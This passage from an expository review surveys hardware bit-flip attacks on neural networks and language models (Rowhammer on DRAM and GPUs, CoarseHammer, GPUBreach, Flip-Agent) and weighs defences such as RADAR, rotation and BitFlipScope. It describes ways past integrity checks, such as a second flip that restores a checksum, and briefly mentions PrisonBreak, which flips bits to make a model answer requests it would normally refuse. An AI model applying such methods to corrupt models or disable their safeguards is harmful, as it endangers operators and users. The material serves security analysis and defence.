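Abumandour and colleagues calculated how often this is possible. Suppose an attacker has tested m pages of memory, each holding 4,096 bytes, and a share p of all cells is weak. If the attack needs r exact bits, each in a different page of the network, and the tested pages are divided evenly among them, the chance that all r bits can be placed on weak cells is

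(1 − (1 − p)^(m ÷ r))^r

The inner part is the chance that at least one of the m ÷ r pages available for a given bit has a weak cell in the right position. The outer power is there because the attacker must flip all r bits.

One gigabyte holds 262,144 such pages. At the median of 33 weak bits per million, the chance of being able to flip one exact bit is 99.98%, but for ten exact bits it is only 0.4%. In a module with 0.01 weak bits per million, the chance for one exact bit falls to about 0.3%. An attack on a quantized network that can use any bit of the fragile numbers still has at least a 94.8% chance in that module.

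The formula assumes that the attacker fixes the list of bits without checking which bits in memory can flip. An attacker who first finds the bits that can flip, and then searches among them for a harmful combination, can do much better.

### Simulated attacks on float32 networks

Hong and colleagues began by building their attack on a physical machine, but switched to a simulation because they decided that results from their own memory chips would be hard to generalise. The simulation used a database of real Rowhammer flips. It covered 12 memory setups, each with between 1,365 and 21,538 flips from 0 to 1, the direction that harms a float32 network.

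A surgical attacker would have to attack a median of 64 rows, with a range from 4 to 4,679, before finding a weak cell that matched a vulnerable weight. At an assumed speed of a fifth of a second per row, the search would take about 13 seconds in the median case and 16 minutes in the worst. These figures were identical for all five ImageNet classifiers, because each had so many vulnerable weights that almost any weak cell in the right position within a weight would match one.

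This attack also depends on a memory-saving feature that merges identical data belonging to different users. If the operator turns that feature off, the surgical attacker needs another way to reach the victim's weights.

Hong and colleagues tested the blind attacker against VGG16 in 25 trials per setup, with up to 300 attempts per trial. On average, 15.6 trials per setup (62%) succeeded. The program running the network crashed in only six of the 300 trials in total, probably because the weights fill most of its memory, so stray bit flips rarely hit anything else.

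Success depended heavily on the memory. The most vulnerable setup, A_2, gave 24 successes in 25 trials. Setup C_1 gave only one, although a single flip was enough to ruin the network in that case. C_1's single success fits the paper's table, which lists 1,365 usable flips for C_1, the fewest of any setup, and 4,781 for I_1. However, a caption in the paper describes C_1 as moderately vulnerable and I_1 as the least vulnerable.

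Every flip in the simulation landed somewhere in the victim program's memory, so the attacker was not completely blind. Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker with some knowledge of how a system allocates memory could confine flips to that memory. Without that ability, many flips would miss the network, and some might crash other programs or the whole machine.

### Attacks on real computers

Yao and colleagues attacked networks on working computers, in what they describe as the first hardware-based attack on quantized networks. They tested 12 architectures for recognising images and speech, all with 8-bit weights. Flipping between 2 and 24 bits reduced each one to roughly the accuracy of random guessing, and the attack took minutes.

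An attacker has poor odds of being able to flip ten bits chosen in advance. DeepHammer succeeds because it searches only among bits that the machine's memory can flip. Yao and colleagues found that a network usually has many harmful combinations of bits, so some remain even after most bits are ruled out. The flips must still be precise, because extra flips outside the chosen set made the attack less damaging.

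The attacker in these tests needed to know the weights, run a program on the same machine and have permission to read the file that held the network, but did not need administrator rights. Yao and colleagues consider this realistic because many services run published networks. They also point out that the attacker has to study the machine's memory in advance.

Abumandour and colleagues removed several of these requirements. They ran CoarseHammer on a desktop computer with up-to-date software and memory with built-in Rowhammer protection. The attacker could not read the weights or the file, and the operating system loaded the network at a different place in memory each time. The table shows the median accuracy after attacks using 16 pages of memory known to contain weak cells.

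| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Chance (%) | Average flips in target numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| ResNet18 | 95.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN (speech) | 92.0 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 64.2 |
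| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 67.0 |

The attack flipped far more bits in the language models than in the image classifiers because the language models' fragile weights fill whole pages of memory, so a flip in nearly any weak cell on those pages changes one of these weights. For the same reason, the attack never crashed a language model. It crashed fewer than 3% of the runs on the smaller networks, where stray flips could hit other data.

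CoarseHammer also works while the weights are changing. Some services keep training their networks on new data, so an attacker's list of harmful bits, calculated from the old weights, may go out of date. In a simulated test, Abumandour and colleagues retrained six image and speech classifiers for 50 rounds and flipped up to four bits at the start of each round. Four of the networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet18 did so in 92% of runs and ResNet50 in 44%, because training repaired some of the damage between flips.

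The attacker must still run a program alongside the victim's on the same computer and already know the network's architecture. Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker has recovered the architecture by one of the methods they cite.

### Attacks on graphics cards

Large networks usually run on graphics cards, which have their own memory. Workstation cards mostly use GDDR memory, while the most powerful data-centre cards use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips. A team at the University of Toronto has published three studies of Rowhammer on these cards, each with more serious results than the last.

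In GPUHammer, the first of the three, Lin and colleagues tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with its error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. They searched four parts of its GDDR6 memory, taking about 30 hours for each, and found only eight weak bits. Two of those bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of float16 weights. By trying different weights at those two bits, they reduced the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers to about 0.1%. For one of the two bits, the average RAD exceeded 99% after eight attempts.

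Two other weak bits lined up with mantissa bits and did almost no damage. The attack failed on float32 weights because none of the weak bits lined up with their highest exponent bit. With so few weak cells, success depended partly on the number format of the weights.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same type of card, again with ECC off, but corrupted its page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. This let an ordinary program read and change everything in the card's memory. They reduced the accuracy of networks on the card from as much as 80% to 0% by altering one instruction in a widely used mathematical library, without changing any weights.

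This changes what an attacker has to know beforehand. Someone who can read all of the card's memory can copy the weights, as *GPUBreach* demonstrates with a language model, and so becomes a white-box attacker. The same access lets an attacker write any value, so they no longer need to depend on weak cells. *GPUBreach* also shows how to use the card to take complete control of the computer, even when nobody else is using it and a standard protection between the card and the rest of the machine is on.

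Both studies were run with error correction (ECC) off, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on as the main defence against such attacks. ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two, but three may go undetected or cause it to flip a bit that was right. This protection is enough when weak cells are so rare that two almost never fall in the same group.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that weak cells are not so rare. Its more intense attack produced thousands of times as many flips on the A6000 as were found in 2025. The table combines its results with GPUHammer's for two other cards.

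| Card | Memory | Flips with ECC off | Result with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | about 114,000 per gigabyte | Uncorrectable errors, about one an hour |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | about 378,000 per gigabyte | No test |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | about 75,000 per gigabyte | No test |
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | about 73,000 per gigabyte | No test |
| RTX 3080, laptop | GDDR6 | None with the 2025 attack | No test |
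| A100, data centre | HBM2e | None with the 2025 attack | No test |

In the four cards that *GPUThor* covers, the researchers counted 387 groups with two wrong bits and two groups with three wrong bits, with ECC off and assuming 16 bytes per group. They then switched ECC on in the A6000 and caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops all work on the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud service. They estimate that an A5000 would have such an error every 20 minutes.

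ECC didn't stop the researchers from gaining unauthorised privileges on the A6000 either. They exploited the fact that some errors got past the code and that programs could keep using corrupted data for about a hundredth of a second after the card detected an error. They could test ECC only on this card because they had rented the other three from a cloud provider that offered no way to enable it.

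### Other ways to change the weights

Rowhammer is attractive to attackers because it needs only software. The laser that Breier and colleagues fired at a microcontroller in 2018 could disturb a calculation very precisely, but it required physical possession of the chip and laboratory equipment. A laser attack may be realistic against a device that an attacker can buy or steal, such as a camera or a car component. It can also reach numbers stored inside the processor chip, which Rowhammer can't.

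Changing the stored file is much simpler. Anyone who can overwrite a network's file can set any weight to any value without weak memory cells or shared hardware, so all the attacks in the earlier sections become easy. The damage survives a restart and affects everyone who loads the altered copy. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, an intruder on the server or someone who publishes a doctored copy of a popular model.

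But the owner can detect a change to the file by comparing it with a trusted copy. That check won't detect a bit that flipped in memory after the network was loaded.

### How practical is the threat?

The need for shared hardware is one reason to doubt that the attacks on DRAM are practical. The attacker has to run code on the victim's machine, and the two programs' data must lie close together in the same memory. A company that runs a large language model may well fill whole servers with it and let outsiders send only text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that two NVIDIA features would prevent GPUHammer's attack on another user's weights: one divides a card's memory between users, and the other reserves whole cards for a single customer.

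All the successful attacks on graphics cards targeted GDDR6 memory, and the one test of HBM memory found no bit flips. Cards such as the A100 and H100 also have error correction inside the memory chips, which hides single flips. So the evidence doesn't show that an attacker could damage a network on the kind of hardware that runs the largest models.

The sceptics' hardest question to answer is why anyone would attack a network this way. An intruder who can take over a computer can steal the weights, read customers' data or shut the service down. Reducing a network to chance accuracy is easy to notice, and the owner can undo it by reloading the weights from their file. An intruder who wants lasting damage could overwrite that file instead.

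Some of these objections have good answers. People do share graphics cards, because cloud software can let several customers' programs take turns on one card while their data stays in its memory. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Operators have a reason to leave ECC off, since it slows machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and uses about 6.5% of the memory. The takeover of a single-user computer also shows that an attacker may need only a harmful program running with ordinary permissions.

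The failure to flip bits in the A100 is weak evidence that it is safe. The same 2025 study found only eight flips in the A6000, and a year later the same group found more than 100,000 per gigabyte. GPUHammer also cites tests on special equipment that produced Rowhammer flips in an earlier generation of HBM. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations of its cards may be affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell designs used in data centres. But nobody in these studies has flipped a bit in a data-centre card with HBM.

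An attacker who starts with few permissions may have no simpler option than Rowhammer for reaching the file or the weights. Flips in memory could also pass for an ordinary hardware fault, at least for a while. The objection that simpler options exist is much stronger once the attacker controls the whole machine, since damaging the network is then only one of many things to worry about. Brain damage seems most dangerous on shared workstations, small cloud services and devices in the field, where an attacker may be able to run code but not to change files.

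All the attacks described here were experiments, run in simulations or on machines the researchers owned or rented. They don't show whether anyone has damaged a working service this way. A real case might be hard to recognise, because restarting the program removes the corrupted weights and the network works normally again.

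## What limits, detects or repairs the damage?

The simplest protection would be memory whose bits don't flip. Error-correcting code stops most accidental flips but not every attack. Abumandour and colleagues discuss several ways to block Rowhammer. One is to count the accesses to each row, which the DDR5 memory standard now provides for. Another is to keep different programs' data physically apart, as a system called Citadel does, which uses 7.2% more memory on average. The researchers expect such separation to stop their own attack, CoarseHammer, and any other Rowhammer attack by one program on another. But these measures need new hardware or changes to the operating system, and they don't help against a laser or an altered file.

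Other defences are meant to limit, detect or repair the damage when bits do flip. Tests against existing attacks can make these defences look stronger than they are, because an attacker who learns of a defence can change the attack.

### Capping the activations

An exponent flip causes harm by producing an enormous activation, so one remedy is to cap activations. Hong and colleagues tried ReLU6, which works like ReLU but turns any number above 6 into 6. In the earlier example, a flipped exponent bit raised a neuron's sum from around 3 to 2.7 × 10³⁷. With ReLU6, the neuron passes on 6, which is still wrong but small enough for the other neurons to influence the answer.

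The table shows the results. In AlexNet and VGG16, the researchers put the caps into networks already trained with ordinary ReLU.

| Network | Activation function | Accuracy (%) | Vulnerable weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | ReLU | 98.1 | 50.2 |
| Digit network | ReLU6, in place during training | 98.2 | 1.4 |
| AlexNet | ReLU | 56.5 | 47.3 |
| AlexNet | ReLU6 | 39.8 | 2.8 |
| AlexNet | Caps set from observed maxima | 56.5 | 5.3 |
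| VGG16 | ReLU | 64.3 | 41.1 |
| VGG16 | ReLU6 | 38.6 | 11.7 |
| VGG16 | Caps set from observed maxima | 64.3 | 12.1 |

The digit network lost no accuracy because it was trained with the cap in place. The larger networks evidently produce many activations above 6 in normal use, and cutting those off destroyed information. Hong and colleagues therefore set a separate cap for each layer, at the highest activation they had observed in that layer. Accuracy stayed the same, but if they measured it on the same images they used to set the caps, it could not have changed, because no activation would have exceeded its cap.

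Capping ReLU outputs doesn't protect the last layer, which feeds into softmax rather than a ReLU. Even with caps, 5.3% of AlexNet's 61 million weights, or about 3 million, remain vulnerable, and an attacker who knows the weights needs only one. Caps help more against random faults. In VGG16, they reduce the chance that a random bit flip does harm from about 1.3% to 0.4%, so an even chance of harm takes about 180 flips instead of 53.

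Capping activations is unlikely to help against many tiny changes to the weights, because these can alter the network's answer while every activation stays within its normal range.

Capping activations also failed against CoarseHammer, because 8-bit activations already have a cap. Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence that caps each activation layer at the largest value it takes on a fifth of the training images. The attack succeeded as often with Ranger as without it on all six convolutional networks. In the earlier layer whose outputs can't exceed 2.54, a channel with a damaged bias may be stuck at 2.54, so another cap at that value changes nothing. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were the two ends of the 8-bit range.

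Stricter limits on the output of every operation, set separately for each channel, helped only ResNet50, where CoarseHammer's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5%. The rate stayed at 96.8% or more on the other five networks. A channel stuck at the top of its normal range still gives later layers no information about the image.

### Training for damage

Sun and colleagues tried to make the weights themselves more resistant to small changes. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L(w). Their method looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change a:

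minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + a) over all changes a of size at most ε

The training program repeatedly uses the gradient to find a small, harmful change to the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss that this change would cause. If the total length of the change is limited to a small ε, the program minimises roughly L(w) + εG, where G is the length of the gradient.

The network with three weights had a loss of 0.0625 and a gradient of length 3.1. With ε = 0.01, its score is 0.0625 + 0.031, or about 0.094. A different set of weights with a loss of 0.07 and a gradient of length 0.5 would score 0.075. Under this method the second set is better, because a small change to its weights does less harm, even though its higher loss makes it worse under ordinary training.

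Sun and colleagues report that the method made networks more robust to changes in their weights and also raised their ordinary accuracy. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation in each training step, but the trained network runs at its usual speed.

This training protects against many tiny shifts, but not against one huge weight. Even a sign flip in a single 8-bit weight can move the network more than 100 times as far as the limit in the example allows.

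Engineers can also train a network on random bit errors. In each step, the program flips random bits in a copy of the weights, computes the copy's loss and uses the gradient to update the original weights. This lowers the average damage across many possible faults, which helps against accidents, but an attacker looks for the unusual faults that still do a lot of damage. The method also works best with integer weights, because a bit flip can change them only by a limited amount. In float32, a single flipped exponent bit could make the loss infinite and leave no usable gradient.

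### Checksums and codes

A checksum is a short number calculated from data known to be correct. If repeating the calculation later gives a different result, the data have changed. Suppose four 8-bit weights are 16, 40, −30 and 5, and the checksum is their sum, 31. Flipping the top bit of 16 changes it to −112, so the sum becomes −97 and the check fails.

RADAR, a defence first tested on image classifiers, divides the weights into groups and keeps a two-bit checksum for each. If a group fails the check, RADAR suppresses all its weights. According to Abumandour and colleagues, RADAR is designed to protect the top bits of 8-bit weights, the usual targets of attacks that search for the bits that do the most damage when flipped.

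An attacker who knows about the checksum can flip a second bit to restore it. In the example, flipping the top bit of −30 changes it to 98, which brings the sum back to 31. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, used this trick on three language models, each of which could be ruined by a single bit flip when undefended. In Qwen2.5-7B, that flip raised perplexity from 6 to 428,000. With RADAR in place, two flips caused the same collapse in all three models without changing a checksum. A long cryptographic checksum would make a matching second flip practically impossible to find, but it takes more computation.

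RADAR can also make accidental damage worse. When Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of all weight bits at random, perplexity rose above 100 in all 1,000 trials on each of four models with RADAR, but in at most 3.4% of trials without any defence. They used groups of 512 weights, so at that error rate about 14% of groups would contain a flipped top bit. Suppressing those groups removes the same share of the weights, nearly all of them undamaged or only slightly wrong. The error rate was very high, amounting to more than 15 million flips in each of the two largest models.

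The checksums take up almost no space, and in Liu and Chen's tests they slowed the reading of a prompt by less than 5%. But in the two largest models timed, each new token took more than twice as long, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory to produce a token, and a full check reads them again. Checking once a minute instead would take only about 0.1% of the time, but damage could go unnoticed for up to a minute. These timings come from Liu and Chen's version of RADAR for graphics cards, so a better version might be faster.

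DeepNcode, by Velčický and colleagues, stores each weight as a longer codeword from a fixed list. Suppose a format stores the two-bit numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 as 00000, 01011, 10101 and 11110. Any two of these codewords differ in at least three places, so flipping one or two bits always produces a word that isn't on the list. An attacker has to flip at least three specific bits to change one codeword into another.

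Velčický and colleagues report that their codes increased the margin of protection by up to 12.4 times for 8-bit weights and 7.6 times for 4-bit weights. The method needs no retraining and doesn't change the network's accuracy, but it increases memory use by at least 50%.

### Guarding only the likely targets

Many defences save time or memory by protecting only the places that known attacks target. HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient-based search would pick. NeuroPots alters some neurons so that their weights look like attractive targets, then monitors those weights with checksums. Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer would avoid both defences, because it doesn't use gradients and flips bits in biases and normalization weights. They also list defences that leave biases unprotected, including one whose designers thought biases were too small for Rowhammer to hit. They base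 these conclusions on how the defences work and did not run the attack against them.

*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes Flip-Agent, an attack on language models that can use software tools. The researchers assumed an unrealistically strong defender, who knew everything about the attack and could make its 50, 75 or 100 most critical bits impossible to flip. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model tested. As with the Llama model that Guo and colleagues attacked, protecting the most vulnerable spots doesn't help much if a model has many others.

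### A second network as a check

A defence called DeepDyve runs a smaller network, known as a shadow model, on the same inputs as the main one. It compares the two answers and runs the main network again whenever they differ. This works well for a passing fault, such as one wrong calculation, because the fault is unlikely to happen twice in a row.

DeepDyve checks a network's outputs against those of a smaller network and reruns the main network when the two disagree. Abumandour and colleagues tested it with a checker half the size of the main network. They flipped 20 bits in each, assuming that an attacker who could work out the main network's architecture could also work out the checker's. DeepDyve raised false alarms on 9% of inputs before the attack and flagged more than 96% afterwards, but rerunning the main network repeated its errors because the flipped bits were still in the stored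 weights.

The alarm is still somewhat useful because an operator who sees nearly every answer flagged knows that something is wrong and can reload the weights. But it might not sound if an attacker damages both networks. A ruined classifier often gives one answer for every image, and if both networks gave the same one, they would always agree.

### Spreading out the signals in a language model

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, so several defences for language models work on the finished model. Liu and Chen's method, Rotated Robustness, spreads large signals over many weights, because the effect of a wrong weight depends on the signal it multiplies. In the three models with a known fatal bit, the affected weight multiplied one of the two largest signals entering its layer.

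It does this with a rotation, a way of mixing a list of numbers that preserves its overall length and can be exactly undone. If X is the list of signals, W the weights and Q the rotation, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Qᵀ reverses the mixing. The rotated signals and rotated weights together give the same output as the originals, apart from rounding.

Suppose a layer multiplies the signals 8 and 0 by the weights 0.5 and 0.3 and adds the results, which gives 4. The simplest rotation replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The signals become 5.66 and 5.66, the weights become 0.57 and 0.14, and the output is still 4. If a bit flip then changes one weight by 1, the output changes by 5.66, whereas the same error in the first weight before the rotation would have changed it by 8.

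The benefit grows with the number of signals. Spreading one signal evenly over 4,096 positions divides its size at each position by 64. The largest signal in one layer of Llama-2-7B reached 9.44, so spread this way it would add only about 0.15 to each position. To save time, the method mixes the largest signals more widely than the others.

Liu and Chen compared the rotation defence with RADAR, FaR and QuaRot. FaR ("Forget and Rewire") spreads the work of important weights across weights that contribute little. QuaRot also rotates signals and weights, but its designers intended it to reduce rounding errors in quantized models, not as a defence.

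The first test applied the progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues separately to each defended version of eight models. The attacker could read the stored 8-bit weights and calculate gradients but didn't know the details of the defence. Without protection, the models failed, meaning their perplexity rose above 100, after 2 to 18 flips. With FaR, every model failed within 46 flips, and with RADAR, every model failed within 100. With Rotated Robustness, six models survived all 100 flips in the test and the other two failed after 79 and 99.

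QuaRot did just as well as Rotated Robustness on five of the eight models, including all those with a billion weights or more. The special design of Rotated Robustness made a clear difference only in the three smallest models, where QuaRot failed after 40 to 80 flips. For larger models, most of the protection seems to come from rotation itself, and some quantized models may already have this protection by accident.

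In the second test, the attacker had full knowledge of each defence. The table shows how many bits the attacker had to flip to recreate the known one-bit failure.

| Defence | OPT-125M | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FaR | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| RADAR | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| QuaRot | 2,714 | 12,341 | 12,264 |
| Rotated Robustness | 1,906 | 6,133 | 12,197 |

The large numbers measure how hard it is to reproduce one particular failure, but a sensible attacker would look for a new weak point in the rotated model instead. Liu and Chen acknowledge that the numbers are not a lower limit for all attacks. The first test is better evidence of robustness because it included a new search, although it stopped at 100 flips and used only one search method.

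Rotated Robustness adds fairly little delay and storage. On an NVIDIA H200 graphics card, it took 5% to 14% longer to read prompts and 0.5% to 10% longer to produce each new token, and it needed less than 0.6% more storage. With FaR, reading prompts took 2.5 to 8.6 times as long, although its designers had tested it on much smaller models and said it needed further work for large ones.

The biggest gap in the protection is that Liu and Chen allowed the attacker to flip bits only in the 8-bit weights of linear layers, which excludes normalization weights, scale factors and the stored data for the rotation itself. CoarseHammer attacks normalization weights, so rotation would probably not stop it. Liu and Chen also cite Flip-S, an attack on scale factors that existing ways of protecting critical bits don't adequately stop.

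The method can't simply rotate normalization weights too, because each of them multiplies one signal, and the order of multiplying and mixing matters. For example, if the normalization weights are 2 and 1, multiplying the signals 8 and 0 and then mixing them gives 11.3 and 11.3, while mixing first gives 11.3 and 5.7. Rotation also wouldn't be enough to protect floating-point weights, since reducing a signal 64-fold hardly matters when an exponent flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

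### Finding and undoing the damage

After a defence detects a fault, someone still has to remove it. BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, looks for the damaged part of a language model and repairs it, with or without a clean copy of the model.

If a clean copy of the model is available, the program runs the same text through both models and compares the lists of signals after each block. The lists should match almost exactly up to the damaged block and then diverge. The program next compares the parts of that block, using checksums to find the altered matrix. It then compares the individual weights in that matrix and replaces the wrong ones. This restored the original accuracy in every case tested. For a model with 16 blocks, the search compares about 17 million weights instead of 1.9 billion.

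Reloading the whole model would have the same result and is much simpler. Karamat and colleagues argue that loading a large model can be slow, and that the saved file may itself be damaged or split into many pieces. But the delay is small for a model of moderate size. An 8-bit model with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, so a drive that reads 2 gigabytes a second can load it in four seconds.

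Comparing the model with a clean copy also requires enough memory and computing power to run a second model. An operator could instead save a checksum for each matrix in advance, use the checksums to find the damaged matrix, and reload only that matrix. BitFlipScope's comparison seems most useful where a reliable second copy is already running. After either kind of repair, the weak memory cells remain and the attacker may be able to repeat the attack.

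BitFlipScope's other method needs only the damaged model. Each block of a language model adds a correction to the list of signals it receives:

new list = old list + α × correction

The program changes α, which is normally 1, for one block at a time, using eight values from 0.6 to 1.4, and measures the loss on 256 exam questions with known answers. Changing α slightly in a healthy block has little effect on the loss. In a damaged block, raising α increases the loss sharply, and lowering α reduces it. The program adds up the changes in loss for each block and picks the block whose total is far above the typical value. It then switches that block off by setting its α to zero.

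Karamat and colleagues tested the method by flipping one critical bit at a time in 8-bit Llama models. It found the damaged block at all four places tested in each of two models. It also found pairs of damaged blocks in the smaller model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU exam questions.

| Model | Before the flip (%) | After the flip (%) | With the damaged block off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 61.0 | 3.2 | 51.0 |
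| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.0 | 3.9 | 56.0 |

Switching off a damaged block can recover about 80% of the lost accuracy without a clean copy of the model, which makes it a good emergency measure. But these models tolerate losing one block better than losing several, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who deliberately spreads the damage. CoarseHammer, for example, can flip dozens of bits in a language model. If those bits are in many different blocks, switching off all those blocks would leave little of the model. Switching off a block that contains a super weight might also ruin a model that depends on that weight.

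*LM-Fix* (2025) describes another system that finds and repairs harmful bit flips without a full reload. Its developers tested it on language models of several sizes, against attacks that included PrisonBreak, which flips bits to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Karamat and colleagues explain that the system regularly runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the result with a stored one. If the two differ, it traces the fault to particular rows and columns of a matrix and calculates the correct weights from backup data. This takes up to 5% more memory. Karamat and colleagues object that an attacker who knows the test input could choose flips that don't affect its result, though they don't demonstrate such an attack.

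### What a proof can cover

These test results don't rule out a better attack. A formal proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, but so far only for very limited kinds. BFAVerifier, by Zhang and colleagues, covers up to four flipped bits in any one parameter of a quantized network, either for one chosen input or for all slightly altered versions of it.

The tool saves time by checking many possible flips together. In a 4-bit format, the number −1 is stored as 1111, and flipping one bit can change it to 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool checks one range that contains the three negative values and another that contains the positive one, and splits a range if the result is unclear. The saving is larger for 8-bit weights, where there are 162 ways to flip one to four bits. The method was up to 30 times as fast as checking each possibility separately.

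Proofs are feasible only for small networks. The largest networks in which Zhang and colleagues checked every parameter had five hidden layers of 100 neurons. They also ran the range calculation on networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons, but only for a sample of each layer's parameters. For the networks with 100 neurons per layer, checking single-bit flips in 8-bit weights took about 12 minutes on average for one unaltered image, so checking all 10,000 images in the standard digit test would take about 83 days on one graphics card.

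The proofs become far harder if the attacker can change two parameters, because a network with 110,000 parameters has about 6 billion pairs. The number of combinations grows with each further parameter the attacker can change. The proofs therefore don't cover the Bit-Flip Attack, which usually changes about a dozen weights in much larger networks.

A proof can still help a defender decide what to protect. In the small digit networks, the range calculation alone showed that at least 99.2% of parameters were safe for a typical image. An engineer could keep the remaining few in better-protected memory, which would rule out any harmful flip in a single parameter for that image. But the risky parameters may differ between images, so the full list to protect could be much longer.

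### The defences compared

The last column of the table lists ways past each defence that researchers have demonstrated, along with others that follow from how it works.

| Defence | Damage it addresses | Main result | Main cost | Way past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps from observed maxima | One huge weight | AlexNet's vulnerable weights fell from 47.3% to 5.3% | Very little | Remaining vulnerable weights; CoarseHammer beat similar caps in tests |
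| Training against the worst small change | Many tiny shifts | More robust weights and higher accuracy | About twice the work per training step | Any large change to a weight |
| Training on random bit errors | Accidental flips | Lower average harm | Retraining | Deliberately chosen flips |
| RADAR | Flipped top bits in 8-bit weights | Delayed failure in several language models | Up to 131% more time per token | A second flip that restores the checksum, shown in tests |
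| DeepNcode | Flips in quantized weights | Up to 12.4 times the margin of protection | At least 50% more memory | Enough flips to form another valid codeword |
| DeepDyve | Passing faults | Flagged over 96% of inputs after CoarseHammer | Running a second network | Lasting damage to the weights, shown in tests |
| FaR | Flips in important weights | Delayed failure in six of eight models | Prompts took up to 8.6 times as long | One to six flips, shown in tests |
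| Rotated Robustness | Flips in 8-bit linear weights | Six of eight models survived 100 chosen flips | Up to 14% more time | Normalization weights and scale factors |
| BitFlipScope without a clean copy | Damage in one or two blocks | Recovered about 80% of lost accuracy | Hundreds of test runs and some lost accuracy | Damage spread over many blocks |
| BFAVerifier | Up to four flips in one parameter | Proof for a chosen input | Minutes to hours per input | Flips in two or more parameters |
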